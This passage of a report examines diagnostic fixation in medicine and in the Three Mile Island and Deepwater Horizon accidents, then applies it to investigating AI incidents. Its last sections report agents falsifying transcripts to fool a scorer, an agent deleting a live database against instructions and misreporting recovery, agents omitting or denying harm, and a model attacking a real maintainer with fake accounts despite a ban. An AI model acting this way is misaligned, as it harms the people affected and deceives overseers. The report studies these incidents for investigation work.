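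Two critics disputed the use of the word "anchoring". In their reply, *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, Ly and Song (2023) agreed that earlier research had dealt with numerical anchors and that controlled experiments would be useful. The study fits the broader definition used here, in which a first idea can also be an anchor. It suggests that doctors who had read the label were less likely to look for contrary evidence. It does not demonstrate lock-in, because it did not follow what doctors believed as such evidence came in.

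### How the findings come to fit

In *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation*, Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney (2009) presented 84 family doctors with a simulated patient, a 60-year-old man who had had chest pain for a week. The pain began while he was lifting a washing machine, and he thought he had pulled a muscle. The doctors could ask for more information, some of which pointed to his heart. The pain eased when he rested, it was getting worse, and his father had had a heart attack at 65. The evidence was fairly evenly balanced, so the safe course was to investigate the heart even if a muscle problem seemed more likely. Forty-seven of the doctors diagnosed only a muscle problem, and 45 of them sent him home with painkillers.

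Those 45 doctors had searched differently. Only 37% of them asked for an electrocardiogram, compared with 82% of the rest, but they were more likely to press on the man's chest to look for a sore muscle. They also interpreted the same findings differently. Kostopoulou and colleagues interviewed 52 of the doctors afterwards and asked what each answer had meant to them. Among those who had asked whether the pain was changing, nine out of ten in the heart group took its worsening as a sign of heart trouble, compared with two out of twelve in the muscle group. One doctor in the muscle group reasoned that torn muscles "can get worse before it gets better", while a doctor in the heart group thought a pulled muscle "would tend to get better or stay static". Another finding was that the pain came on in the garden. One doctor in the muscle group described gardening as "work at rest", although pain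 during exertion is a classic sign of heart disease.

Doctors gave these explanations after making the diagnosis, so some may be justifications. Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues (2012), in *Information Distortion in Physicians’ Diagnostic Judgments*, set out to measure the bias while doctors were still deciding. They use the term information distortion for when people change how they evaluate new information so that it supports a belief they are forming. In their experiment, 102 doctors read three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. The opening information favoured one of them. The doctors then rated how far each of several neutral findings favoured either diagnosis. A control group of 36 doctors rated the same findings in random order and separately from the cases, so they had no leading diagnosis.

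Doctors who had a leading diagnosis rated neutral findings as more supportive of it than the control group did, and this effect was stronger the more they believed in the diagnosis. The effect was not large, averaging 1.78 points on a 21-point scale among the less experienced doctors and 1.04 among those with more than ten years in practice.

The third case ended with findings that contradicted the opening. Of the doctors who had initially leaned the way the opening pointed, 56% stuck with that diagnosis. This is weaker evidence of lock-in than it looks. *Predecisional information distortion in physicians’ diagnostic judgments* (Nurek, Kostopoulou and Hagmayer, 2014), which reused the cases, explains that the closing findings for one doctor were the opening findings for another. By the end, every doctor had seen the same evidence, with three strong findings on each side, so if the order had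 made no difference, about half should have ended up where they started. When Nurek and colleagues ran the experiment with 96 doctors, a third finished on the side of the opening diagnosis and 54% on the side of its rival. The most recent findings seem to have counted for more than the first ones in that experiment, and the bias in rating neutral findings is better supported than lock-in.

Nurek and colleagues also asked their doctors to rate each finding twice, once for each diagnosis. The doctors mostly marked down the support for the diagnosis they didn't prefer, by about one point on an 11-point scale, and barely exaggerated the support for the one they did. A second experiment, which compared 85 doctors' ratings with ratings the same doctors gave a month earlier or later, had the same result. But rating scales can affect which kind of distortion appears, a problem that Nurek and Kostopoulou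 (2016) examined in *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*.

The distortion appears to affect the final decision. Nurek, Kostopoulou and Vadillo (2016), in *The Role of Predecisional Information Distortion in Misdiagnosis*, gave 148 family doctors a case that could be harmless or serious. The doctors chose a diagnosis after reading a brief description, then gathered information and chose again. Those whose first choice was the serious diagnosis had almost five times the odds of ending with it. In the statistical analysis, the doctors' biased ratings of the information accounted for that entire link. Of the doctors who ended with the harmless diagnosis, 70% did not refer the patient to a specialist, although the evidence warranted a referral.

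Doctors who reached the wrong conclusion in this experiment looked at as many findings as those who reached the right one. This suggests that premature closure is not only a matter of stopping too soon, since a doctor can keep searching and still misread the findings. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* reports three experiments in which doctors who were more certain at the start asked for less information, evaluated it with more bias and changed their diagnosis less often.

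### Passing it on

Doctors call the last step diagnosis momentum. A label gains authority as it passes from one team to the next, even though nobody has added evidence for it.

*An elderly woman with ‘heart failure’* (Mull, Reilly and Myers, 2015) describes a case in which a first diagnosis hardened. The patient came to an emergency department with a cough, weight loss and two months of worsening breathlessness. She spoke only Spanish, so her son gave her history, without an interpreter. The emergency doctor ordered a diuretic to clear fluid and told the night doctor that her heart failure had flared up, though nobody had confirmed that she had ever had it.

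The night doctor had six other patients to admit and could not question the emergency doctor, whose shift had ended. The problem list for the day team gave heart failure as the only diagnosis and cited a blood test and a chest X-ray as confirmation. The patient did not improve over the next two days. On the third day, two junior doctors suggested that the X-ray might show a lung disease. The senior doctor dismissed the idea, and they did not bring it up again.

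On the fourth day her old medication lists arrived, and the team learned she had been taking a drug that suppresses the immune system. A heart scan ordered on the first day, which had been lost in a cardiologist's queue, turned out to be normal. She had tuberculosis and a pulmonary embolism, and died about two weeks after a laboratory test pointed to tuberculosis.

By the third day the team had settled on a diagnosis. They knew about the weight loss, the failed treatment and the doubts about the X-ray. But the people making the decisions had not received the heart scan or the medication lists, which did most to change the diagnosis. Similarly, news of the message board had not reached OpenAI's leaders. The hospital's review also resembles OpenAI's account of its own case. The staff discussed interpreters, medication lists and delays in reading scans, but avoided discussing how the doctors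 had reasoned.

Mull and colleagues chose this case for teaching, so it cannot show how common diagnosis momentum is. But there are good reasons to expect it at handovers. According to *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition*, a 2026 review, the receiving team takes over the diagnostic reasoning and the outstanding tests along with the patient, and surveys of American teaching hospitals have found that handover practice varies widely. If the outgoing doctor passes on the conclusion without the doubts, the incoming doctor cannot easily tell whether it was a guess or a finding.

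### Bias or missing knowledge?

Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, examined 100 diagnostic errors to find out what caused them. They drew the cases from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety of the patients were harmed, including 33 who died. They found faults in the doctors' thinking in 74 cases and faults in the organisation, such as poor communication, in 65; 46 cases had both. Premature closure was the most common single cause, and lack of knowledge was uncommon.

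More recent findings are similar. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care; a scoping review*, from 2025, includes a study of patients whom emergency departments sent to ordinary wards but who needed intensive care within 48 hours. Anchoring was the most prominent bias in cases where the diagnoses did not match.

The trouble with studies like these is that the reviewers know the first diagnosis was wrong. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) asked 37 physicians to read eight cases and pick out the biases from a list. The ending implied a correct diagnosis in half the cases and an error in the other half. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed correct and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. Their agreement about which biases were present was hardly better than chance. Zwaan and colleagues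 had recruited them from a society devoted to improving diagnosis, so they were not novices.

This is a serious problem for Graber and colleagues' ranking of causes. They also had no correct diagnoses for comparison, and doctors may stop searching just as early when their diagnosis is right. But the physicians' failure to agree on the biases in a case file does not mean that the doctors in the file had none. The experiments by Kostopoulou and colleagues do not rely on hindsight, because they compare how doctors with and without a leading diagnosis rate the same finding.

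The main opposing view is that doctors go wrong chiefly because they do not know enough. Geoff Norman, who studies medical education at McMaster University in Canada, has argued this with collaborators for years, and *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, which he wrote with Pelaccia and colleagues, again treats knowledge as central to diagnostic skill. If quick, biased thinking were the main problem, doctors should improve when they slow down, but in most experiments they have not. Doctors who take longer over a case are, if anything, less accurate (though hard cases also take longer), and telling them to be careful and systematic has made little difference. Whether checklists and deliberate reflection do better is a separate question.

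The washing-machine case suggests both a lack of knowledge and a failure to apply it. The man's pain had spread to his right arm, which can be a sign of a heart attack, although textbooks emphasise the left. Of the 40 doctors who asked whether the pain spread, only seven interpreted the answer correctly. Even in the heart group most did not, and the simplest explanation is that they did not know right-arm pain could be a sign. By contrast, Kostopoulou and colleagues report that every doctor knew that pain brought on by exertion and relieved by rest is typical of heart disease. The muscle group did not apply this knowledge to the patient.

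A small 2013 study, *Assessment of Diagnostic Skills in Specialist Examinations Should Include Lessons Learnt From Misdiagnosis*, suggests that the second situation may be common. Nine trainees examined patients after receiving the kind of misleading background that had led to a real misdiagnosis. They found the key signs in 8 of 35 encounters. When the examiners then asked a direct question without the misleading background, the total rose to 29. A direct question also hints at where to look, so the higher figure overstates how often the trainees would have found the signs with no background at all.

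Gaps in knowledge and bias may both explain the same error. A doctor who cannot think of tuberculosis has no reason to look beyond heart failure. Al Essa and colleagues argue that insufficient knowledge makes doctors susceptible to bias, and that in their earlier experiments the effect disappeared among doctors who knew which findings separate diseases that look alike. General experience is less reliable protection. Long-serving doctors distorted neutral findings less in the 2012 experiment, but they did no better than trainees with the washing-machine patient. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of how much bias and gaps in knowledge each contribute to diagnostic failure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, concludes that they contribute to a similar degree, and that training aimed only at bias has had inconsistent results.

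### From doctors to incident responders

The effect of an early label on the search for evidence probably carries over to AI incidents. The doctors in the veterans' hospitals could see the patient and read a full medical record, yet a nurse's brief note was still associated with different tests. An engineer who opens a ticket marked "suspicious login" has less information, and the label may affect which logs anyone reads.

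Biased reading of findings should also occur in AI incidents, because it is not limited to medicine. Nurek and colleagues cite studies that found it in auditors, salespeople and the general public, and family doctors had some of the lowest levels on record. If responders behave like those doctors, they are more likely to undervalue evidence for the alternative explanation, for example by deciding that an odd file on a server could mean anything. They will seldom exaggerate the case for the explanation they favour. Diagnosis momentum also seems likely when an incident outlasts a shift, but the medical evidence does not show how strong it would be.

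The sizes of these effects should not be applied to AI incidents. Most of the experiments used written cases with two possible answers, whereas the 2:10 a.m. alert had nine possible explanations. Doctors can also look up base rates, meaning how common each disease is among similar patients. About one in 90 of the breathless patients in the veterans' study had an embolism, and a doctor can weigh a triage note against that figure. Nobody knows what proportion of strange connections from a test environment come from an agent knowingly exceeding its scope. Without a base rate, responders have less reason to doubt the first label, and a reviewer will find it harder to show that they should have doubted it.

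Responders also get less feedback than doctors. A family doctor sees many patients with chest pain and eventually learns what was wrong with some of them. A responder may handle one serious AI incident in several years and never learn for certain why the agents behaved as they did. Ten years of experience may therefore help a responder less than it seems to have helped the doctors in the 2012 experiment.

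Missing knowledge is therefore probably a bigger part of the problem for responders than for doctors. The senior doctor who dismissed the junior doctors' suggestion could have read about tuberculosis in any medical textbook. Responders have few equivalents to that textbook knowledge. One is the timing comparison that led Alibaba's researchers to their own agent.

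## Why did industrial operators keep a wrong diagnosis?

Most of the medical experiments used written cases, so the patient's condition did not get worse while the doctor was thinking. People who run a power station, an oil rig or an operating theatre, like those who respond to AI incidents, have to diagnose a problem that keeps changing, partly because of their own actions.

In *Behind Human Error* (1994), a book about accidents in complex systems, Woods and colleagues call a wrong assessment a fixation error only if it persists and the operators had access to cues that could have led them to revise it. Such an assessment usually starts out reasonable and becomes wrong as the incident develops. Woods and colleagues also point out that operators have to ignore some contrary evidence, because false alarms are frequent in many plants and someone who reacts to every signal may never form a coherent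 picture.

### Three patterns of fixation

One of the three patterns De Keyser and Woods described in 1990 is "this and nothing else", in which people stick to one explanation or plan and may repeat an action several times even though they can see it isn't working. *On Reducing Fixation Errors* (Ortega and Nasrullah, 2019) describes a healthy man who needed a breathing tube through his nose for oral surgery. When the team had trouble getting air into his lungs, they decided that his airways had gone into spasm and did not consider that the tube might have kinked. He died from lack of oxygen.

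In "everything but this", people consider many explanations but never the right one. Ortega and Nasrullah give the example of an eight-year-old boy whose intravenous feed contained ten times the prescribed potassium. His heart stopped, and the team that tried to revive him never thought of potassium as the cause.

In the "everything is fine" error, people discount the signs of trouble, so they never look for a cause. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig did this in 2010, when they accepted a failed safety test as a success. A list of possible causes might have saved the man with the breathing tube, but it is little use to a crew who think nothing is wrong.

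### Three Mile Island

In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania tried to keep a reactor from overfilling with water while it was losing water. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, reconstructed the morning almost minute by minute.

At 36 seconds past 4 a.m. on 28 March, the pumps that fed the plant's steam generators stopped. The steam generators normally carry heat away from the reactor, so the reactor's cooling water grew hotter and expanded. A relief valve opened to let off the pressure, and within seconds the reactor shut itself down. So far the plant was working as designed. The valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A light on the control panel showed that the power holding the valve open had gone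 off. No light showed the valve's actual position, and the operators assumed it had closed.

The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank that holds roughly equal amounts of water and steam. The operators used the water level in this tank to judge whether the whole system had enough water. They had also learned in training not to let the tank fill completely, or "go solid", because without the cushion of steam they would struggle to control the pressure and might damage the system.

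Two minutes into the accident, the pressure dropped sharply and emergency pumps automatically began injecting about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The water level in the pressurizer was still rising. About two and a half minutes later, Edward Frederick, one of the operators, shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He later testified that the rising level had made him believe "we were soon going to have a solid system".

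About a minute after that, the water in the reactor began to boil. Steam bubbles took up room in the reactor and pushed water into the pressurizer, so the level there rose further. The operators had helped to cause this rise by cutting the injection, but they took it as more evidence that the system was too full and began to drain water off.

Over the next hour or so, they had plenty of evidence against their diagnosis.

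| When | What the operators could observe | How they responded | What it indicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minutes | Pressure fell and temperature held steady while the pressurizer level rose | They relied on the level | A leak |
| First two hours | The pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F (141°C); one procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve | They thought the pipe was still hot from when the valve first opened | The valve was still open |
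| 4:11 | An alarm signalled high water in the sump, the drainage pit of the reactor's containment building | They did not recognise a leak | Water was escaping from the system |
| About 4:20 | Instruments counted more neutrons than normal | They did not recognise its importance | Steam was displacing water in the core |
| About 4:20 to 4:39 | The sump held more than six feet of water | They stopped the sump pumps, in case the water was radioactive | A large leak |
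| After 5:00 | The main coolant pumps shook violently | They shut the pumps down to avoid damaging them | The pumps were moving steam as well as water |

Some of these readings were weaker evidence than they look. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, testified that the pipe had often been at about 198°F before the accident because one of the valves leaked slightly. A reading of 200°F was therefore nearly as likely with the valve shut as with it open. A reading of 285°F was much stronger evidence that the valve was open. If Zewe's explanation was right, the pipe would also cool, so the operators could have tested it by taking another reading half an hour later.

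The operators knew that the combination of high level and low pressure was harder to explain. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and had "never seen" the two together. The crew had not seen this either, in the plant or on the training simulator. They were not complacent, but they seem to have had no other explanation that fitted.

Eight minutes into the accident, someone noticed that no emergency water was reaching the steam generators because two valves that should have been open were closed. An operator opened them. According to the President's Commission, the closed valves made no significant difference to the outcome but distracted the operators from the main problem.

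At 6:22 the operators finally shut a second valve, called the block valve, which stopped the leak. The President's Commission left open whether a newcomer deserved the credit. Leland Rogers, who represented the reactor's manufacturer at the plant, recalled asking during a conference call soon after 6:00 whether the block valve was shut. Kunder sent somebody to find out, and the answer was that it was shut. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, but also that he and his colleagues had closed it because they could think of nothing else to do. Kunder had himself been a newcomer more than an hour and a half before the valve was closed, and he was as puzzled as the crew.

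The operators still had the wrong diagnosis after the leak stopped. The reactor needed more water, but they did not restore the emergency injection for almost another hour. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core may have been above the water. The accident released little radiation but wrecked the reactor. The commission concluded that the core would have survived if the operators had left the injection running, even with the valve stuck open.

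### The Deepwater Horizon pressure test

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon were preparing to leave a well they had drilled for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. They had pumped cement to the bottom to keep oil and gas out, and they checked the seal with a negative-pressure test, which involves reducing the pressure inside the well below that of the surrounding rock. If the cement is sound, nothing flows and the pressure stays down. But the pressure in the drill pipe kept building up again. The crew went ahead anyway, and that evening the well blew out, killing eleven people.

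The US National Academies trace the Macondo blowout to the decision to proceed even though repeated tests had indicated that the cement had failed. President Obama's national commission blamed the crew's failure to conduct and interpret the pressure test properly, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout*. The pressure data showed that fluid was flowing into the well.

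The explanation for the abnormal pressure was a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid above a closed rubber seal was squeezing the fluid below it. The commission's chief counsel found that BP's own managers on the rig had accepted implausible explanations for the result, according to *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit*, a summary by his law firm, Bartlit Beck. Less than a week after the blowout, one of the managers was still telling senior engineers "I believe there is a bladder effect" and attributing the test results to it rather than to failed cement.

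If he meant what he said in the message, he still believed his diagnosis after about the strongest refutation possible. But he also had strong reason to defend a decision that had just led to eleven deaths, so the message is poor evidence of how certain he had been during the test.

The crew did have one sign that the cement was sound. A second pipe into the well, the kill line, showed no flow. But the commission thought that a thick fluid the crew had pumped down earlier might have clogged the line, and a clogged line shows no flow whatever the state of the cement. If the chance of a blockage was one in three, the line would show no flow at least a third of the time even in a leaking well, so the lack of flow could be at most three times as probable with sound cement as with failed cement. This is modest support for sound cement, and it had to outweigh the evidence of a leak from the pressure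 that kept coming back.

The operators at Three Mile Island kept working on a reading that baffled them, but on the rig the bladder effect gave people a reason to stop. Once they had that explanation, repeating the test could not help much, because the bladder effect would explain the same result every time. They needed to ask what they would expect to see from the bladder effect but not from a leak.

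The Deepwater Horizon case also differs from the Hugging Face incident, in which important evidence apparently never reached OpenAI's leaders. People on the rig who could have halted the work had seen the abnormal pressure themselves.

### Thirty-nine trainees and a blocked tube

After an accident, investigators can study only the crew that had it. To see how different people respond to the same problem, Rudolph (2003), in *Into the big muddy and out again*, put 39 trainee anaesthetists one at a time through the same simulated emergency. Each took over the care of a woman, played by a computer-controlled mannequin, who urgently needed her appendix removed. Her oxygen level began to fall because mucus had partly blocked her breathing tube. An asthma attack, a collapsed lung or too little muscle relaxant could also have seemed plausible, but some of the evidence contradicted each of these explanations.

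Rudolph tracked what the trainees said and did, then reviewed the video with them. She sorted them into four groups. Stalled trainees barely formed a diagnosis. Fixated trainees quickly settled on a plausible but wrong one. Vagabonding trainees jumped between diagnoses without testing any thoroughly, a habit the psychologist Dietrich Dörner had earlier described among public policymakers. Adaptive trainees thought of one or more plausible diagnoses and worked through the steps that would confirm or rule them out. *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) gives the results.

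| | Stalled | Fixated | Vagabonding | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 2 | 11 | 17 | 9 |
| Solved the breathing problem | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Different diagnoses considered (average) | 1.5 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| Times they considered their favourite diagnosis (average) | 3.0 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Different treatment steps taken for a diagnosis (average) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

Vagabonding was more common than fixation and just as unsuccessful. The trainees who vagabonded thought of more possible causes than those who solved the problem, but took fewer than half as many steps to test them. Those who fixated considered almost four diagnoses on average, but kept returning to one.

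The averages are partly circular, because Rudolph had sorted the trainees by this kind of behaviour. The study also covers only trainee doctors in one emergency, so the proportions could be quite different elsewhere. But every trainee faced the same patient in the same simulator. Rudolph concluded that the failures came from limits in reflection and communication rather than in technical knowledge.

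### How one process leads to opposite failures

Why would doctors with similar training fail in opposite ways? Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll (2009), in *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving*, built a computer model to find out. In the 2008 version, a simulated doctor has a leading diagnosis and one rival. The leading diagnosis has a plausibility between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.5, and three processes run at the same time:

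- **Acting.** The doctor works through tests and treatments. Each takes time and produces evidence, which supports the diagnosis if it is right and contradicts it if it is wrong.
- **Interpreting.** The doctor uses the evidence to update the plausibility of the leading diagnosis. The more plausible it already seems, the less weight the doctor gives to the evidence.
- **Cultivating alternatives.** The rival gains plausibility as long as the problem remains unsolved, but more slowly if the doctor is confident in the leading diagnosis. If the rival overtakes it, the doctor switches and has to start again with the tests for the new diagnosis.

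The rule for interpreting evidence creates a self-reinforcing loop. As a simplified example, suppose the doctor's confidence is 0.8, the latest results alone would justify only 0.2, and the doctor averages those results with a presumption that the diagnosis is right, which counts as 1. If each gets half the weight, confidence falls to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. If the results get only a tenth of the weight, confidence rises to 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.92, even though the results are evidence against the diagnosis.

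Every new diagnosis therefore has what Morrison and colleagues call a honeymoon period. The doctor has only just started testing it, so there is little evidence against it, and the self-reinforcing loop raises its plausibility faster than results come in. Results accumulate as the doctor keeps acting, and if the diagnosis is wrong, they can end this period.

Morrison and colleagues ran the model with three wrong diagnoses followed by the right one, and varied only how strongly the doctor's confidence reduced the weight of the evidence. At a moderate setting, the doctor held each wrong diagnosis long enough to test it, dropped it, and settled on the right one. At a strong setting, the doctor never abandoned the first diagnosis. At a weak setting, the doctor dropped the wrong diagnoses even faster but also dropped the right one, because the confirming results came in too slowly to keep it ahead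 of the next idea.

A little stubbornness is therefore useful in the model, and training people to avoid fixation could make them more likely to jump between diagnoses without testing them. The usual advice for fixation is to think of more alternatives. That would have been bad advice for 17 of Rudolph's trainees, who needed to test the ideas they already had.

How quickly people can test an idea also matters. When Morrison and colleagues varied the time needed for each step from 1 to 16 minutes, faster testing kept some doctors from vagabonding, and near the threshold a small change in speed determined whether they did. If a response team needs three hours to get an agent's logs and somebody proposes a new theory every ten minutes, the team will probably abandon the right theory along with the wrong ones. Morrison and colleagues expect vagabonding to be most likely when the stakes and urgency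 are high, information arrives late, there are many plausible explanations and the problem is new. Most of these conditions would be present in a serious AI incident.

The model's designers built it to reproduce Rudolph's four groups, so it offers an explanation of her results, not independent evidence for them. They acknowledge that other versions of the model could also reproduce the groups. For example, a doctor who is slow to think of alternatives will also fixate, even without an unusual bias in reading the evidence.

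The model also assumes that acting on a wrong diagnosis produces evidence against it. At Three Mile Island, the operators' actions did lead to further warning signs, such as the shaking pumps, but also raised the water level, the reading the operators trusted most. In the model, a doctor can become more confident in a wrong diagnosis only by misjudging the evidence, but the operators' own actions had changed the evidence.

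### Were the operators to blame?

Some critics object to explaining such accidents by the operators' psychology. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a post on the nuclear energy blog Atomic Insights, attributes the operators' actions to their training. The President's Commission largely agreed. It accepted that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it did not consider operator error the fundamental cause.

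The control room was badly suited to an emergency. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and Craig Faust, the other operator on duty, said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind. The operators could read the pressure and temperature of the reactor's water, but no display combined them to show that it was boiling. The training simulator could not reproduce the conditions they faced. The procedure for a stuck relief valve did not explain that the reactor would keep losing coolant until someone closed the block valve.

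The best evidence for the objection is an earlier incident at Davis-Besse, another power station with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open there. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency injection, as Frederick would 18 months later. Since two crews made the same mistake from the same misleading reading, one person's stubbornness is unlikely to be the cause. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in a memo 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident that operators needed clear instructions for this situation, but nobody passed any on to them.

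On the Deepwater Horizon, too, the crew had little guidance, because neither US regulations nor industry standards explained how to run or interpret a negative-pressure test. Bartlit Beck also reports that a reorganisation at BP seems to have affected decisions in the weeks before the blowout, and quotes the question "What is my authority?" from an internal complaint.

But poor equipment and training do not explain everything. The Davis-Besse crew closed their block valve after about 20 minutes, while the Three Mile Island crew took more than two hours. Davis-Besse was an easier emergency, with the reactor at only 9% power, but it shows that operators could recover from the misleading level. Rudolph's trainees all had the same monitors, and seven of them solved the problem. Under one procedure at Three Mile Island, operators were supposed to close the block valve once the pipe below the relief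 valve reached 130°F, but they had stopped taking that threshold seriously because the valve had leaked for so long.

The two explanations are also hard to separate, because a misleading display causes harm by leading people to wrong conclusions. *Behind Human Error* describes a heart operation in which a pump that controlled the flow of a drug sounded an alarm that seemed to mean no drug was flowing, when in fact the drug was pouring in. When the patient's blood pressure fell, a doctor pressed "off", which cut the power to the pump but left the tube open. The team then ruled out the drug as the cause of the low pressure because the pump was off. They kept the patient alive with other drugs and found the real cause only when the bag of fluid was nearly empty.

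People misread the "off" switch and the light at Three Mile Island in the same way. Each showed that a command had been given, but people took it as proof that the command had worked. Responders to an AI incident can misread a list of revoked passwords or halted runs in this way too. OpenAI's staff, for example, reported a complete shutdown several days before they achieved one.

After Three Mile Island, nuclear plants improved their displays, adopted procedures that start from symptoms instead of a diagnosis, and added a technical adviser to each shift.

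## What makes an AI incident hard to re-diagnose?

An AI incident is hard to re-diagnose partly because the suspected system may have tampered with the evidence. Much of that evidence is text the system wrote, sometimes on machines it had taken over. The operators at Three Mile Island also had confusing evidence, but they could assume that the reactor had not altered it. Responders to an AI incident also have to explain behaviour that the system's developers did not predict, and the people who could help often work in other teams or organisations.

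### Altered records

Agents have falsified records in at least one real incident. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts from the Hugging Face attack and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them. All the changes they saw were small. Whenever the agents gave a motive in their reasoning, it was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

That motive is only partly reassuring, because a transcript altered to fool a scorer can also mislead a human reader. The agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, so investigators could learn of their plans by reading it. An agent trying to deceive investigators would have reason to disguise its reasoning too, and the 7% includes only what investigators could detect. So far, it is plausible but not established that a system would alter evidence to mislead investigators.

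Genuine evidence can also mislead responders. According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package server's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Responders who traced that takeover to the agents then running would have correctly identified which agents carried it out, but missed the earlier agents whose work made it possible.

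### A model's account of itself

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, a business that runs events for software founders. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. By his account, the agent then told him that the data could not be restored. He tried anyway and recovered the data, which he might have given up on if he had believed the agent.

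The agent also said that it had panicked. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested a more mundane explanation, that the project's software tests used the live database, so running them wiped it. They built two copies of such a project, one with a shared database and one with a temporary database for tests, and asked current models to fix a bug in each. The models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions without it. This shows that an agent can cause the same loss just by running tests to check its work, though it cannot prove what happened in 2025.

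False accounts are common in these experiments. In 77 of the 136 sessions where Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm, its final message omitted or denied the harm. A smaller version of GPT-5.6 did the same in 18 of 49. Many of these agents may not have noticed that anything had gone wrong. Wang and colleagues had an AI model check 164 harmful sessions, and it found none in which the agent had named the danger before acting, although in 64 of them the agent had already read something that revealed it. An agent's report of success is therefore weak evidence that no harm occurred, and if the report proves false, that is weak evidence of concealment.

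### Replaying an attack

Investigators can test an explanation of a model's behaviour with a replay test, rerunning the model in a reconstruction of the incident with one factor changed. The most detailed example concerns an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI set Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI left internet access on and disabled the safeguards that normally block hacking. The model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, a human rejected the code and investigators found no real-world harm.

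Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. An obvious diagnosis was that it was mistaken about what was real. If so, it should have stopped once it had better information.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet. In separate runs, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was within the exercise's scope.

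With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But it attacked when it resumed the task, and with all 16 additions it did so in every run. The researchers then added a section that read "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Such limits normally come from the user or the system's standing instructions, so a ban placed there might have worked better.

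Missing information therefore does not explain the attack. But the researchers could control only what the model read, not what it concluded. Even with the ban in place, Mythos 5 sometimes decided that the maintainer was simulated. The model may have made a real mistake that evidence could not correct.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. For example, the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often inferred from it that the maintainer was an AI agent. A human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file, so the file's likelihood ratio is close to 1. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of such invalid arguments, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 reasoned much like the doctor who called gardening "work at rest". It also used more of these arguments than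 less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain them.

However, the researchers drew up the list knowing that the maintainer was real, and a bad argument for a true conclusion is easier to overlook. The comparison between what the model said and what it did is stronger evidence because it doesn't rely on anyone's judgement of the arguments, though the result depends somewhat on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in three models, including Mythos 5, instead of six.

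A model may also answer differently when questioned at the end of an incident than at the start. As Mythos 5 got further into the task, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated, though the evidence did not support this. An investigator who asked only at the end might take that answer for the belief that led to the attack.

### When the model suspects a test

A model may correctly suspect that a replay is not real, which can distort the result in either direction. It may attack more freely than it would in real life if it thinks the servers and people are simulated, or behave better if it thinks somebody is testing its conduct.

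The first effect is a particular problem when the question is whether a model attacked because it thought its target was unreal. Suppose a model that disregards harm attacks in 90% of replays, while an honestly mistaken model attacks in only 10% once it has learned that the target is real. An attack then favours disregard by a likelihood ratio of 9. Now suppose the honestly mistaken model recognises half of the replays as replays and attacks in 90% of those. It then attacks in 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50% of replays overall, and the likelihood ratio falls to 90 / 50 = 1.8, which is only weak evidence of disregard.

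Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their replay results because, in a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Mythos 5 did so in fewer than 10% of runs, which makes its replay results more credible, although a model may not write down every suspicion.

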